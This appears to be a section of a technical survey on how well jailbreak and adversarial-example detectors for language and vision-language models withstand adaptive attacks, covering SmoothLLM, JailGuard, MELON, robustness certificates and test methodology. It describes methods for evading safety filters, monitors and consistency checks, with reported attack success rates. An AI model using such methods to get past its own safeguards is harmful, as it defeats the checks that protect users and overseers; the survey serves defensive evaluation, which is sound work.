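### Does text output stop the attack?

A chatbot's answer consists of discrete words, often chosen at random, which makes attacks on images harder but doesn't prevent them. Instead of differentiating the finished answer, the attacker can differentiate the probabilities the model computes for every possible next word, which change smoothly with the image. The attacker can also average out the noise from random word choice, much like the noise from random transformations.

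How much agreement an attacker needs depends on the detector. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a second model to label each complete answer as harmful or harmless, which reduces free text to two classes. SmoothLLM's vote is similar, and an attack passes it by working on more than half of the copies. JailGuard flags an input if even one answer is different enough.

Suppose each altered copy produces the attacker's answer 70% of the time, independently of the others. The attack would win a SmoothLLM-style majority vote over ten copies 85% of the time, but all eight copies in a JailGuard-style check would produce that answer only 6% of the time. An attack that beats SmoothLLM may therefore fail against JailGuard. But the attacker doesn't need identical answers, because benign answers also vary in wording and JailGuard has to tolerate some differences.

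Stronger alterations would make agreement harder to achieve, but they also disturb ordinary inputs. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that mild blur changed between 2% and 17% of their models' answers, depending on the model and the questions.

### SmoothLLM under attack

Text prompts are harder to optimize than images because an attacker can change a pixel slightly but not a character. Gradient attacks on text are still unreliable, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues note in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of adaptive attacks on 12 defences. GCG, the best-known gradient attack on text, makes about 256,000 queries to optimize a 20-token string.

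Robey and colleagues used GCG for their own adaptive test of SmoothLLM. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that, with ten copies, attacks optimized against SmoothLLM were no stronger than attacks optimized against the undefended model, and presents this as evidence of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues treated the same pattern as a warning sign in their study of image defences. GCG may have been too weak to exploit knowledge of the defence. No other team appears to have published an attack optimized against SmoothLLM.

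Some attacks still get past it. *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) tested its own attack and two earlier ones, PAIR and AutoDAN, against three ways of altering the characters in a prompt. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Defence | PAIR | AutoDAN | Semantic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 90% | 92% |
| SmoothLLM, swapping characters | 48% | 56% | 100% |
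| SmoothLLM, inserting characters | 62% | 78% | 96% |
| SmoothLLM, replacing a block of characters | 52% | 74% | 100% |

The paper suggests that its attack survives because it relies on the prompt's meaning, whereas the earlier attacks depend on particular keywords. It adds that garbled prompts may look unlike the ones the model learned to refuse, so altering a prompt could make the model less safe. Neither effect requires the attacker to know about SmoothLLM. JailGuard also missed some attacks that the model answered consistently, even though the attacker did no optimization.

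Defenders can respond by changing the wording instead of the characters. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposes rewriting each copy of the prompt while trying to preserve its meaning. In tests with three models and three attacks, it reports a better balance between safety and usefulness than the other defences it tested. This should help when a jailbreak depends on exact wording. But a rewrite that preserves the meaning of ordinary requests will often preserve the meaning of harmful ones too, so a jailbreak that gets past the model's safety training because of its meaning will often survive.

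### Can an input be harmful and consistent at once?

A successful attack on a jailbreak detector has to overcome the model's safety training, elicit a harmful answer and evade detection, all with the same input. Of the differences from image classifiers, only this one could mean that no evading input exists, at least within a fixed perturbation budget. Yun and colleagues' detector worked much better with an adversarially trained image classifier, perhaps because fooling the classifier used up most of the budget. A vision-language model that is hard to jailbreak might protect its detector in the same way.

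However, the two goals conflict less for JailGuard than for many image detectors. Making the model comply more reliably also tends to make its answers more alike. Unlike Roth and colleagues' detector, JailGuard has no check for attacks that succeed too reliably.

Recent work on detectors that read a model's internal activations shows that the conflict can vary greatly. JBShield flags a text prompt only if it finds both a signal of harmful content and a signal of a jailbreak. Its developers reported that no attacks succeeded in some settings, even when the attacker tried to weaken the harmful-content signal. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) tried several attack objectives against it on Llama-3-8B. The best one succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations of the detector, and 53.4% of the time in its best setting.

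Derya and Sunar then built their own detector, which checks the model's refusal signal across several layers and word positions. Their strongest attack against it succeeded only 7% of the time and took 13 times the computation. They explain that the attacker has to suppress the refusal signal to jailbreak the model, but keep it looking normal to evade the detector. This conflict could be a real barrier, though the only evidence so far is their own test. Derya and Sunar also cite Bailey and colleagues, who bypassed other activation-based detectors by optimizing for a harmful answer and normal-looking activations at the same time.

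*GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports an adaptive test of a guard that combines several checks. The attacker optimized against only one check, rewording prompts to make them look less like known jailbreaks. More prompts got past that check, but the guard's overall detection rate improved. The test therefore doesn't show whether a prompt could evade all the checks.

### What is access to the model worth?

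Many attackers can't get gradients because their target model is available only as a service. Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured how much this matters by having a second, separately trained vision-language model judge the first model's answers. The table shows the average over nine pairs of models, on the same scale as before.

| Attacker's access to the second model | Correct answer ranked above wrong one |
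|---|---|
| No attack | 0.69 |
| None, using images made without it | 0.59 |
| Its accept-or-reject decisions | 0.62 |
| Its scores, for 600 queries | 0.50 |
| Its gradients | 0.22 |

Attackers who saw only scores could make the check useless on average, but they needed gradients to reverse it. Attacks also transferred poorly between models. Images that lowered the first model's score by 0.44 to 0.76 on this scale lowered another model's by at most 0.05. Withholding gradients can therefore protect a monitor considerably.

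Jailbreak images may transfer better. In *Multi-Faceted Attack* (AAAI 2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues optimized an image using only the part of MiniGPT-4 that processes pictures. On five other open models, the image raised the average rate of harmful answers from 14.5% to 53.5%. The increase ranged from 7.5 percentage points on Llama 3.2 to 60 on mPLUG-Owl2. Jailbreaks may transfer more easily because many different harmful answers count as success, while the attack on confidence scores had to preserve one exact answer.

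### Attacking several safeguards together

The main experiment in *Multi-Faceted Attack* tested 17 vision-language models, eight open and nine commercial. The commercial systems combined safety training, standing instructions to the model, and filters on its inputs and outputs. The attack had separate components aimed at the safety training, the filters and the image processing. Five people judged each answer, and the majority decided whether it fulfilled the harmful request.

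By that measure, the attack succeeded 58.5% of the time overall and about 52% of the time on commercial models. GPTFuzzer, an older text attack, did almost as well overall, at 54.3%, but never succeeded against GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini or GPT-4.1. A tester who used only GPTFuzzer would have concluded that those three models were secure, but the new attack succeeded against them 42.5%, 42.5% and 20% of the time, respectively. With an automatic judge, the new attack's success rate on GPT-4.1 was 40%, twice the rate found by human judges.

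Combining the components didn't always help. On six open models, the full attack succeeded 72.9% of the time on average, compared with 63.3% for the best single component. But on Qwen-VL-Chat, the image and safety-training components each succeeded at least 65% of the time alone, while the full attack succeeded only 35% of the time. An attacker may find it much harder to meet several conditions at once than to meet each one separately. None of the safeguards compared answers across altered copies of an input, so the study doesn't measure how much harder a consistency check would make the attack.

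### The Attacker Moves Second

Nasr and colleagues tested whether adaptive attacks could beat 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model reads while doing a task, such as a calendar entry. Three of the defences add or repeat instructions to the model, three retrain it on known attacks, four use a separate model as a filter, and two rely on a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

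The researchers chose an attack for each defence from four types: gradient optimization, reinforcement learning, automated search and human testing. In the automated search, which didn't need gradients, a language model proposed new inputs based on the results of earlier ones, using at most 800 queries per scenario. Against filters, the search also received the filter's confidence score and decision. The table compares this search with a fixed attack on simulated office and travel tasks. The median number of queries covers only successful searches.

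| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Search | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | Search | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Protect AI filter | 15% | 90% | 30 | 0% | 81% | 81 |
| PromptGuard filter | 26% | 94% | 21 | 0% | 75% | 45 |
| PIGuard filter | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| Model Armor filter | 28% | 90% | 22 | 0% | 56% | 76 |
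| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 0% | 71% | 110 |

MELON is the closest of the 12 to a consistency check. It runs the model once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a neutral one, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same action both times, whereas JailGuard raises one when its runs disagree. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the fixed attack succeeded 23% of the time. A search that used no information about MELON raised this to 76%, and one that used full knowledge of it reached 95%, so most of the gain came from searching rather than from knowing the defense.

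These tests mostly concern prompt injection. The two defences aimed at jailbreaks, RPO and Circuit Breakers, did no better. The best attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers. Neither defence compares outputs.

More than 500 people also took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded on each one, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours people, because many of them could try each scenario and the search ran only once. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A detector that resists a good automated attack can therefore still fail against people.

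### Do queries and logging protect the detector?

Checking several copies multiplies the computation. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) counts six model responses for every answer when SmoothLLM uses six copies. An attacker who practices on a private copy of the system has to generate all the responses, but one who uses the service sends a single prompt and the provider runs the copies. Even if the provider passed on the cost, 800 attempts would cost only about $8 at the price Zhang and colleagues gave for an eight-copy text check, about one cent.

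Logging could matter more. In the competition, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%, although it made little difference on GPT-5. If a provider can link failed attempts and block the attacker after ten or twenty, a success rate of 0.4% per attempt may be low enough to make the detector a practical barrier to attackers who depend on queries. Nasr and colleagues leave this question open, because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how difficult it was. Monitoring doesn't stop someone who optimizes an image on an open model and submits it once.

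### How far does this predict a full test of JailGuard?

The prediction is strongest for open models, whose parameters the attacker has. EOT has already defeated random smoothing on two such models, and JailGuard's alterations are public. JailGuard's 88% detection rate on images would probably fall under the same kind of attack, but how far is much less certain. The smoothing test used only added noise, while JailGuard also rotates images, and a perturbation usually has to be larger to survive several kinds of alteration. Nobody has measured how large it would have to be to keep a harmful answer consistent across all eight copies.

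The prediction is weaker for a closed model because it assumes that a jailbreak image can both transfer to the model and survive the alterations there, and the existing studies test these two properties separately. *The Attacker Moves Second* is a good reason to distrust claims based on fixed attacks, but the 12 defences it tests work differently from JailGuard, so its 90% attack success rates don't estimate how often JailGuard would fail.

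## What can be proved about a detector's robustness?

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated set can alter a model's decision on a given input. Failed attacks can't establish that a detector is secure, because a better attack may exist. Certificates exist for image classifiers, a few detectors and, since 2023, some language-model safeguards. Another proof links detection to classification and casts doubt on many published detection results.

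### A robust detector yields a robust classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) treats a detector as a classifier that can also reject an input. The detector is robust on an image $x$ within distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every other image within $\epsilon$. The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything.

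Given such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust within $\epsilon/2$. For a possibly altered image $\hat x$, it works as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If the detector accepts it, output the detector's label.
2. Otherwise, search the images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for any image $x'$ that the detector accepts.
3. Output the detector's label for $x'$. If there is no such image, guess.

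Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to get $\hat x$. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, the label is correct, because $\hat x$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If the detector rejects it, a complete search must find something, because the clean image $x$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image $x'$ first, but the triangle inequality gives

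$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon.$$

The detector correctly labels every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$ that it accepts, so the label of $x'$ is correct too. A detector that is robust on 90% of images at a budget of 8/255 therefore yields a classifier that is robust on at least 90% at 4/255. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

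Tramèr also proves the reverse. Given a classifier that is robust within $\epsilon/2$, a detector can reject any input that has a differently labelled image within $\epsilon/2$. If an attacked image within $\epsilon$ of $x$ got through with a wrong label, the midpoint between the two images would also have that wrong label. But the midpoint is within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, where the classifier is always right, so no such image can get through. However, the detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust.

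For a detector built on a neural network, the search in step 2 is a hard optimization problem, and nobody knows an efficient method that always finds an accepted image. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a fast detector that is far more robust than any fast classifier.

Tramèr argues that such a detector would still be surprising. The new classifier needs more computation than the detector when it runs but no more training data, and nobody knows how to turn extra computation into much better robustness. Robustness seems to be limited more by data. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy under attack on the training images, but much lower accuracy on new ones. This argument depends on what researchers currently know how to do and isn't part of the proof.

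### Using the proof to check published claims

Tramèr applied the result to 14 published detectors. For example, Miller and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 imply that their detector is robust on at least 75% of images at an $L_2$ distance of 2.9. If so, there is a slow classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 30%.

Many of the original papers didn't report robust accuracy directly. In those cases, Tramèr started from 100% and subtracted the classifier's ordinary error rate, the false positive rate and the share of attacks missed. For Raghuram and colleagues' detector on CIFAR-10, these were 5%, 20% and 19%, which left 56%. The table compares four of the claimed robust accuracies with those of the best classifiers at half the distance.

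| Detector | Dataset and distance | Claimed robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, $L_2$ 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best one known, though none of their developers had claimed such a breakthrough. Most had tested only against fixed attacks, but Tramèr treated their results as claims about every attack within the budget, which may be more than some of them meant to claim.

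Roth and colleagues' detector was one of the two whose claims looked plausible, even though logit matching had already reduced its detection rate to 0%. The check can therefore identify suspiciously strong claims, but a claim that passes may still be wrong.

Certified results fit the theory closely. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a detector by other researchers had 37% at 8/255. At twice those distances, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the detector had 32% at 16/255. Two pairs of results are little evidence, and Tramèr cautions that the comparison means less for certified defences. With unlimited computation, anyone could certify a robust classifier by checking every image around the input, so it wouldn't be surprising if a slow classifier had a better certificate.

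### Randomized smoothing

The certified counterpart of a consistency check is a vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and return the most common label:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[C(x+\delta)=c\big],\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

If the most common label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, no change with an $L_2$ length below

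$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the result of the vote. With only two classes, this simplifies to $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which is also a safe value when there are more. Suppose $\sigma=0.5$ and 99% of noisy copies get the label "dog". Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33, the radius is 1.16. Every image within that distance also gets the label "dog", whatever method the attacker uses.

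The proof works because moving an image by a small distance $r$ also moves its cloud of noisy copies by $r$, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Even then, the share of copies labelled "dog" is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma\big),$$

which stays above one half until $r$ reaches $R$. The proof assumes nothing about the network, although in practice developers train it on noisy images so that it can recognize them.

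The defender can only estimate $p_A$, and a good estimate takes many copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. At that confidence level, eight copies can't certify anything, because even if all eight get the same label, the lower bound on $p_A$ is only 42%.

On ImageNet, certifying one image took 110 seconds. The smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, and a version with more noise had 12% at a radius of 3. The noise also lowered their accuracy on clean images, to 67% and 44% respectively. Both radii are small for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, where an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.03 allows an $L_2$ change of up to 11.6.

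### From voting to flagging disagreement

When some copies disagree, a vote still returns the majority label, but a consistency-based detector raises an alarm. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker inside the certified radius can still make the vote nearly even, which causes their system to decline to answer. In a detector, the same attack would cause a false alarm. To be secure against evasion, the detector needs a different guarantee, that the copies will rarely agree on a wrong label.

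For Gaussian noise, such a guarantee follows from Cohen and colleagues' bound. If the attacker moves the image by $r$, the share of copies with any wrong label is at most $\Phi(r/\sigma-\Phi^{-1}(p_A))$. Suppose a detector accepts an image only if $N$ independent noisy copies all get the same label. An attack can pass only if every copy gets a wrong one, so

$$\Pr[\text{attack passes}]\le \Phi\big(r/\sigma-\Phi^{-1}(p_A)\big)^N.$$

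The table continues the example with $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.99$, using eight copies. The unaltered image passes this check 92% of the time.

| Distance moved | Most copies that can be wrong, on average | Does the certificate protect the vote? | Highest chance that the attack passes the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37% | Yes | 0.04% |
| 1.16 | 50% | Limit of the certificate | 0.4% |
| 1.5 | 75% | No | 10% |
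| 2.0 | 95% | No | 68% |
| 2.33 | 99% | No | 92% |

The check gives some protection beyond 1.16, where the vote's certificate ends, but at 2.33, twice that distance, an attack could pass as often as the original image. Tramèr's proof has the same factor of two. The guarantee covers only a single attempt on an image for which the defender has established a high $p_A$, and it doesn't cover rotation or blur.

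A disagreement detector can have a certificate that doesn't depend on chance if one of its alterations is sure to remove the attack. Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *PatchGuard++*, do this for adversarial patches limited to one small square of the image. Their detector moves a mask across the network's internal features and raises an alarm if a confident masked prediction differs from the original one. The certificate has three requirements:

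- The patch is no larger than a known size.
- Wherever the patch is, at least one mask hides every feature it can affect.
- With each mask applied, the network labels the clean image correctly and confidently.

The mask that covers the patch leaves the same features as it would on the clean image, so the network gives the correct label. If the attacked image has a wrong label without the mask, the two labels disagree and the detector raises an alarm. Attackers can't avoid this even if they know every parameter. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) had used a similar argument with masks on the image itself.

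For a patch covering 2% of the image, PatchGuard++ had 96.1% clean accuracy and 91.8% certified accuracy on Imagenette. On all of ImageNet, the figures were 62.1% and 35.5%. The third requirement is much harder to meet with ImageNet's thousand classes than with Imagenette's ten.

Later detectors do better, but *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best previous ones still failed to certify about a quarter of ImageNet images. The paper's method, HiCert, can certify an image even if some masked copies get the wrong label, as long as the network has low confidence in those labels. The tradeoff is that HiCert raises an alarm whenever the network has low confidence in its label for a masked copy, so it can also flag benign images.

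Feature squeezing and JailGuard don't meet the second requirement. Blur, rotation and fewer colours may weaken an adversarial change, but none is guaranteed to remove it. Tramèr's proof also doesn't apply to patches, because patch size isn't a true distance. Two small patches in opposite corners don't fit inside one patch of twice the size, so the triangle inequality fails. *PatchCleanser* (2021) shows that recovering the correct label can even be practical for patches. When the masked copies disagree, it applies a second round of masks to determine which label is right.

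### Why jailbreaks don't fit these proofs

Tramèr's proof and randomized smoothing both start with a clean input that has a known correct label, and both limit the attacker to a small change. A jailbreak often has no clean original because the underlying request is already harmful, and the attacker can rewrite it completely. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) points out that attackers don't need to hide their changes from people and can add text longer than the request. A distance limit large enough to cover every rewriting would also cover harmless requests, which need a different answer.

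A certificate can apply to a wrong decision as well as a right one. If a model complies with most noisy copies of a harmful request, the majority vote is to comply, and smoothing can certify that no small change to the request will make the model refuse.

The proofs do apply to a narrower problem, in which a model refuses a harmful request, or a filter flags it, and the attacker then adds a few words or slightly alters an accompanying image. The original request can serve as the clean input, with "refuse" or "flag" as its correct label. The certificates proposed for language models and vision-language models mostly address cases like this.

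### Certificates for text

Kumar and colleagues' method, erase-and-check, runs a safety filter on a prompt and on shortened versions of it, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them. To protect against up to 20 tokens added at the end, it removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20. If an attacker has added 20 tokens or fewer, one of these versions is exactly the original request, so one alteration is certain to remove the attack, as with the patch masks.

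The certificate therefore assumes only that the filter would flag the original request. Llama 2, used as the filter, flagged 92% of the harmful prompts tested, so the certified detection rate is 92%. The method correctly accepted 97% of safe prompts. The certificate does not cover attacks that reword the request instead of adding to it, because no shortened version of the reworded prompt matches the original.

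The number of checks needed depends on where the attacker can add tokens. Protecting against 20 tokens added at the end of a prompt takes 21 checks. If the 20 tokens can form a block anywhere in a 100-token prompt, it takes up to about 2,000. If they can be scattered, the number of checks grows exponentially with the number of tokens added.

SmoothLLM's guarantee makes a much stronger assumption. If each altered copy of a jailbreak fails with probability $a$, the chance that at least half of $N$ copies fail is

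$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}a^t(1-a)^{N-t}.$$

With ten copies, this probability is 99.4% if $a$ is 80%, but only 62% if $a$ is 50%. To calculate $a$, Robey and colleagues assume that a jailbreak always fails once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. The guarantee depends on this numerical version of the fragility assumption, so it doesn't cover an attack optimized to be less fragile.

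*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that the assumption rarely holds even for existing attacks. As more characters changed, the success rates of two known attacks fell gradually rather than dropping to zero at a particular $k$. The paper replaces "always fails" with "fails with at least a certain probability" and estimates that probability from data. This describes the tested attacks better, but a new attack could have a different failure rate. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents a theoretical analysis of smoothing-based defences in general and a method that disrupts a prompt, then rectifies it to keep the answers useful.

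Random deletion can give a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the attack works. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, randomly delete parts of the text that an attacker could have changed, and certify the result against a limited number of changed tokens. If each randomly shortened copy keeps 10 of 100 tokens and the attacker has changed five, about 58% of copies contain none of the changed tokens, whichever five they are. Recognizing a harmful request from fragments is difficult, so Cheng and colleagues train the model to do it. They report that the success rate of gradient attacks on Llama-3 fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, but this is a test result, not the certified rate.

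### Certificates for images with text

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* keeps the harmful request fixed and adds noise to the image. If its judge model labels most answers harmless, Cohen and colleagues' formula gives a certified radius for the image. One of the four requests plotted had no certificate because LLaVA 1.6's answers were mostly harmful. With 100 noisy images, certification took 2.8 seconds on four graphics processors, and the average radius was about half that obtained with 10,000 images.

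The certificate's proof allows the judge to make mistakes, but assumes that it mislabels harmful and harmless answers equally often. Suppose instead that the judge labels 20% of harmful answers as harmless and never mislabels a harmless one. If only 40% of the answers are harmless, it will label 52% as harmless. With enough samples, the method would then certify a model that usually gives harmful answers.

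*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers changes to the image and text together. The paper proves that separate certificates for image and text can't simply be combined, because an attacker might stay within both limits and still change the joint decision. Its method adds noise to the image, randomly replaces tokens at the end of the prompt, and certifies that a safety filter will keep flagging the input.

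The test used pairs of images and captions that the filter classified as safe separately but unsafe together. Among the 100 examples with a nontrivial certificate, the average image radius was 3.76 when the attacker could add one token. The certificates covered about three added tokens on average, and almost nothing could be certified for five or more, while GCG adds 20. Each input took about 500 seconds on a high-end processor.

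Even these limits depend on a very sensitive filter, which flags an input if more than about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies looks unsafe. This makes evasion difficult but could also cause many false alarms. Delattre and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing makes the filter less accurate on ordinary inputs, mainly because it alters the text.

None of these certificates covers a detector like JailGuard. Certifying it would require proving a limit on how similar a model's free-text answers could become across rotated, blurred and recoloured copies of a jailbreak. The existing proofs avoid that problem by reducing every answer or prompt to a label such as "harmful" or "harmless".

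## What must a test show before a detector is called robust?

Few detectors have a certificate of robustness, so most claims of robustness rest on failed attacks. An attack can fail because the detector works or because the tester ran the attack badly, and the success rate is low either way. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) provide principles and a long checklist for such tests in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but they warn against following the checklist mechanically, because a completely ineffective defence could probably satisfy every item.

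### Stating what the attacker can do

A test needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues point out that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. If a developer says only that a detector "resists attacks", a critic can beat it by replacing the whole image, and the developer can dismiss any subtler attack as unrealistic.

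The tester should assume that the attacker knows how the detector works, which security researchers call Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender can still keep a small secret, such as a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and attackers can't learn it by querying the system. A rotation angle drawn at random for each input qualifies, as long as the attacker knows the range of angles. The attacker should also know which transformations the detector uses, because that list is part of the design.

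A perturbation budget limits how much an attacker may change an image. Jailbreaks have no natural limit, but a tester can set an artificial one, as some certificates do. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that researchers have mostly avoided such restricted problems, although progress on them would be easier to measure.

The threat model should also state how much computation and how many queries the attacker can use. Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't secure in any deep sense if an attacker can break it in 24 hours with a cluster of graphics processors. A claim that depends on limiting queries to a live service should state the limit.

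### Fixing the threshold and counting successes

The tester should set the threshold on one collection of benign inputs, measure the false positive rate on another, and only then run the attacks. Choosing the threshold after seeing the attacks' scores makes a detector look better than it would be in use. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal activations, uses false positive rates of 5% and 1%. It also examines whether a threshold set on curated benign prompts still works on prompts closer to real traffic. Establishing a low false positive rate takes a lot of data. With 300 benign inputs, for example, the threshold for a 1% rate depends on the three highest scores.

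An attack succeeds only if the same input achieves its aim and passes the detector. Suppose a tester runs 200 attacks, with these results:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Achieves the attacker's aim | 90 | 10 |
| Doesn't achieve it | 20 | 80 |

The detector flagged 55% of all the attack inputs and 90% of those that would have succeeded without it. With the detector in place, 10 of the 200 attacks succeeded (5%), compared with 50% without it. A paper that reports only one of these figures can make the detector look mediocre or excellent, depending on which one it reports.

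Deciding whether an input achieved its aim is harder for jailbreaks, and most researchers use a language model as the judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six common judges and notes that they define success differently. *JailMeter* (2026) counts a jailbreak as successful only if the answer reflects the malicious intent and is complete. By that standard, the judge from HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, was correct 79.7% of the time, but only 52.7% of the answers it counted as successes met the standard. These figures imply that the judge would count about 34% of answers as successes when the true rate was 22%.

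Scoring errors can also favour the defence. Rando and colleagues describe a detector that filters answers in much the same way as the judge, and can get a nearly perfect score because the judge misses the same harmful answers as the detector. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand to make sure the attacks weren't exploiting the scoring.

The tester also has to control what the detector can read during the test. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) kept the attack, prompts, guardrail and judge the same and changed only the text in one of the guardrail's internal slots. Depending on that text, the guardrail's benefit was statistically significant in three of four settings or in none, a difference that a stronger attack wouldn't have revealed.

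### Building the attack

Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with something close to plain gradient descent on the complete system, including the detector and any preprocessing. They make the attack more complex only when the simpler version fails. If a defence has many components, it can also help to identify the one or two that matter and target those.

For a randomized detector, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random choices first. The tester draws one set of transformations, such as eight particular rotations, and attacks the detector while it uses only those. If the attack fails, it probably has a bug, because the randomness can't be the cause. Once the attack works, the tester can gradually restore the randomness, averaging gradients over new draws (EOT) and replacing steps such as rounding with differentiable approximations (BPDA).

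The next step is to adapt the attack's objective. Tramèr and colleagues draw the same two lessons from all three consistency-based detectors they broke. The attacker should choose an objective that makes the attack simpler, and a better value of that objective should always mean a stronger attack. A tester can check the second point without running anything, by imagining an input that scores perfectly on the objective and asking whether it would pass the detector. The attack that Roth and colleagues ran on their own detector fails this check because an input with a perfect score would be overconfident, and the detector flags overconfident inputs.

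The tester then varies the settings until the results level off. At that point, doubling the number of steps, adding random restarts or sampling more transformations per step should no longer produce more evasions. Carlini and colleagues say gradient attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps at a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, but they mention a case that needed a million. Levelling off shows only that the attack has done as well as it can on its objective.

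A tester who tries several attacks should count an input as a success for the attacker if any of the attacks works. Suppose one attack works on half the inputs and another works on the other half. Their average success rate is 50%, but an attacker who can use both succeeds every time.

Finally, people who didn't build the detector should try to break it. Nasr and colleagues ask companies to give human testers the details of every defence in the system, and ask academic developers to release code that others can easily query. Without code, outsiders must first rebuild the defence, which took five times as long as testing it in the study of nine ICLR 2018 defences. The attack may need only small changes. Derya and Sunar cite researchers who beat Circuit Breakers, a defence that retrains a model to resist jailbreaks, every time after making three changes to the attack used in the defence's original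 evaluation.

### Signs of a weak test

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) provides automatic checks for six signs of a failed attack. The table lists these signs, followed by a seventh that Carlini and colleagues recommend checking. The loss is the quantity the attack tries to reduce.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero, so the loss doesn't fall | A step such as rounding | Use a differentiable stand-in |
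| The loss differs greatly between almost identical inputs | Randomness or an unstable model | Average over random draws or nearby inputs |
| The loss is still falling when the attack stops | Too few steps, or steps that are too small | Use more or larger steps |
| The attack finds a working input but returns another | An error in the attack code | Keep the best input found |
| The input beats the system the attacker optimized against but not the real one | The objective leaves out the detector or another component | Include the whole defence |
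| An attack with no perturbation limit fails | The search is stuck, often where the loss is flat | Change the objective |
| A black-box attack works on inputs where the gradient attack fails | Misleading gradients | Repair the gradient attack |

Pintor and colleagues found the error in the fourth row in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. The code returned the last image of the search even if an earlier one had fooled the model. This matters for detectors because a search may find an image that fools both the classifier and the detector, then move past it. To check whether the loss is still falling, Pintor and colleagues compare the lowest loss so far with its value ten steps earlier. If it has fallen by at least 1% of its total range, the attack should have continued.

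An attack with no perturbation limit should always succeed on an image classifier, even one with a detector. A detector with a 5% false positive rate would accept about 95% of ordinary photographs from another class, and the attacker could substitute any one of those for the original image. Jailbreaks have no equivalent check, because nobody can be sure in advance that a successful input exists. A tester can instead try a new attack on a defence known to be broken, or on a model deliberately built to be vulnerable, as Carlini and colleagues also suggest.

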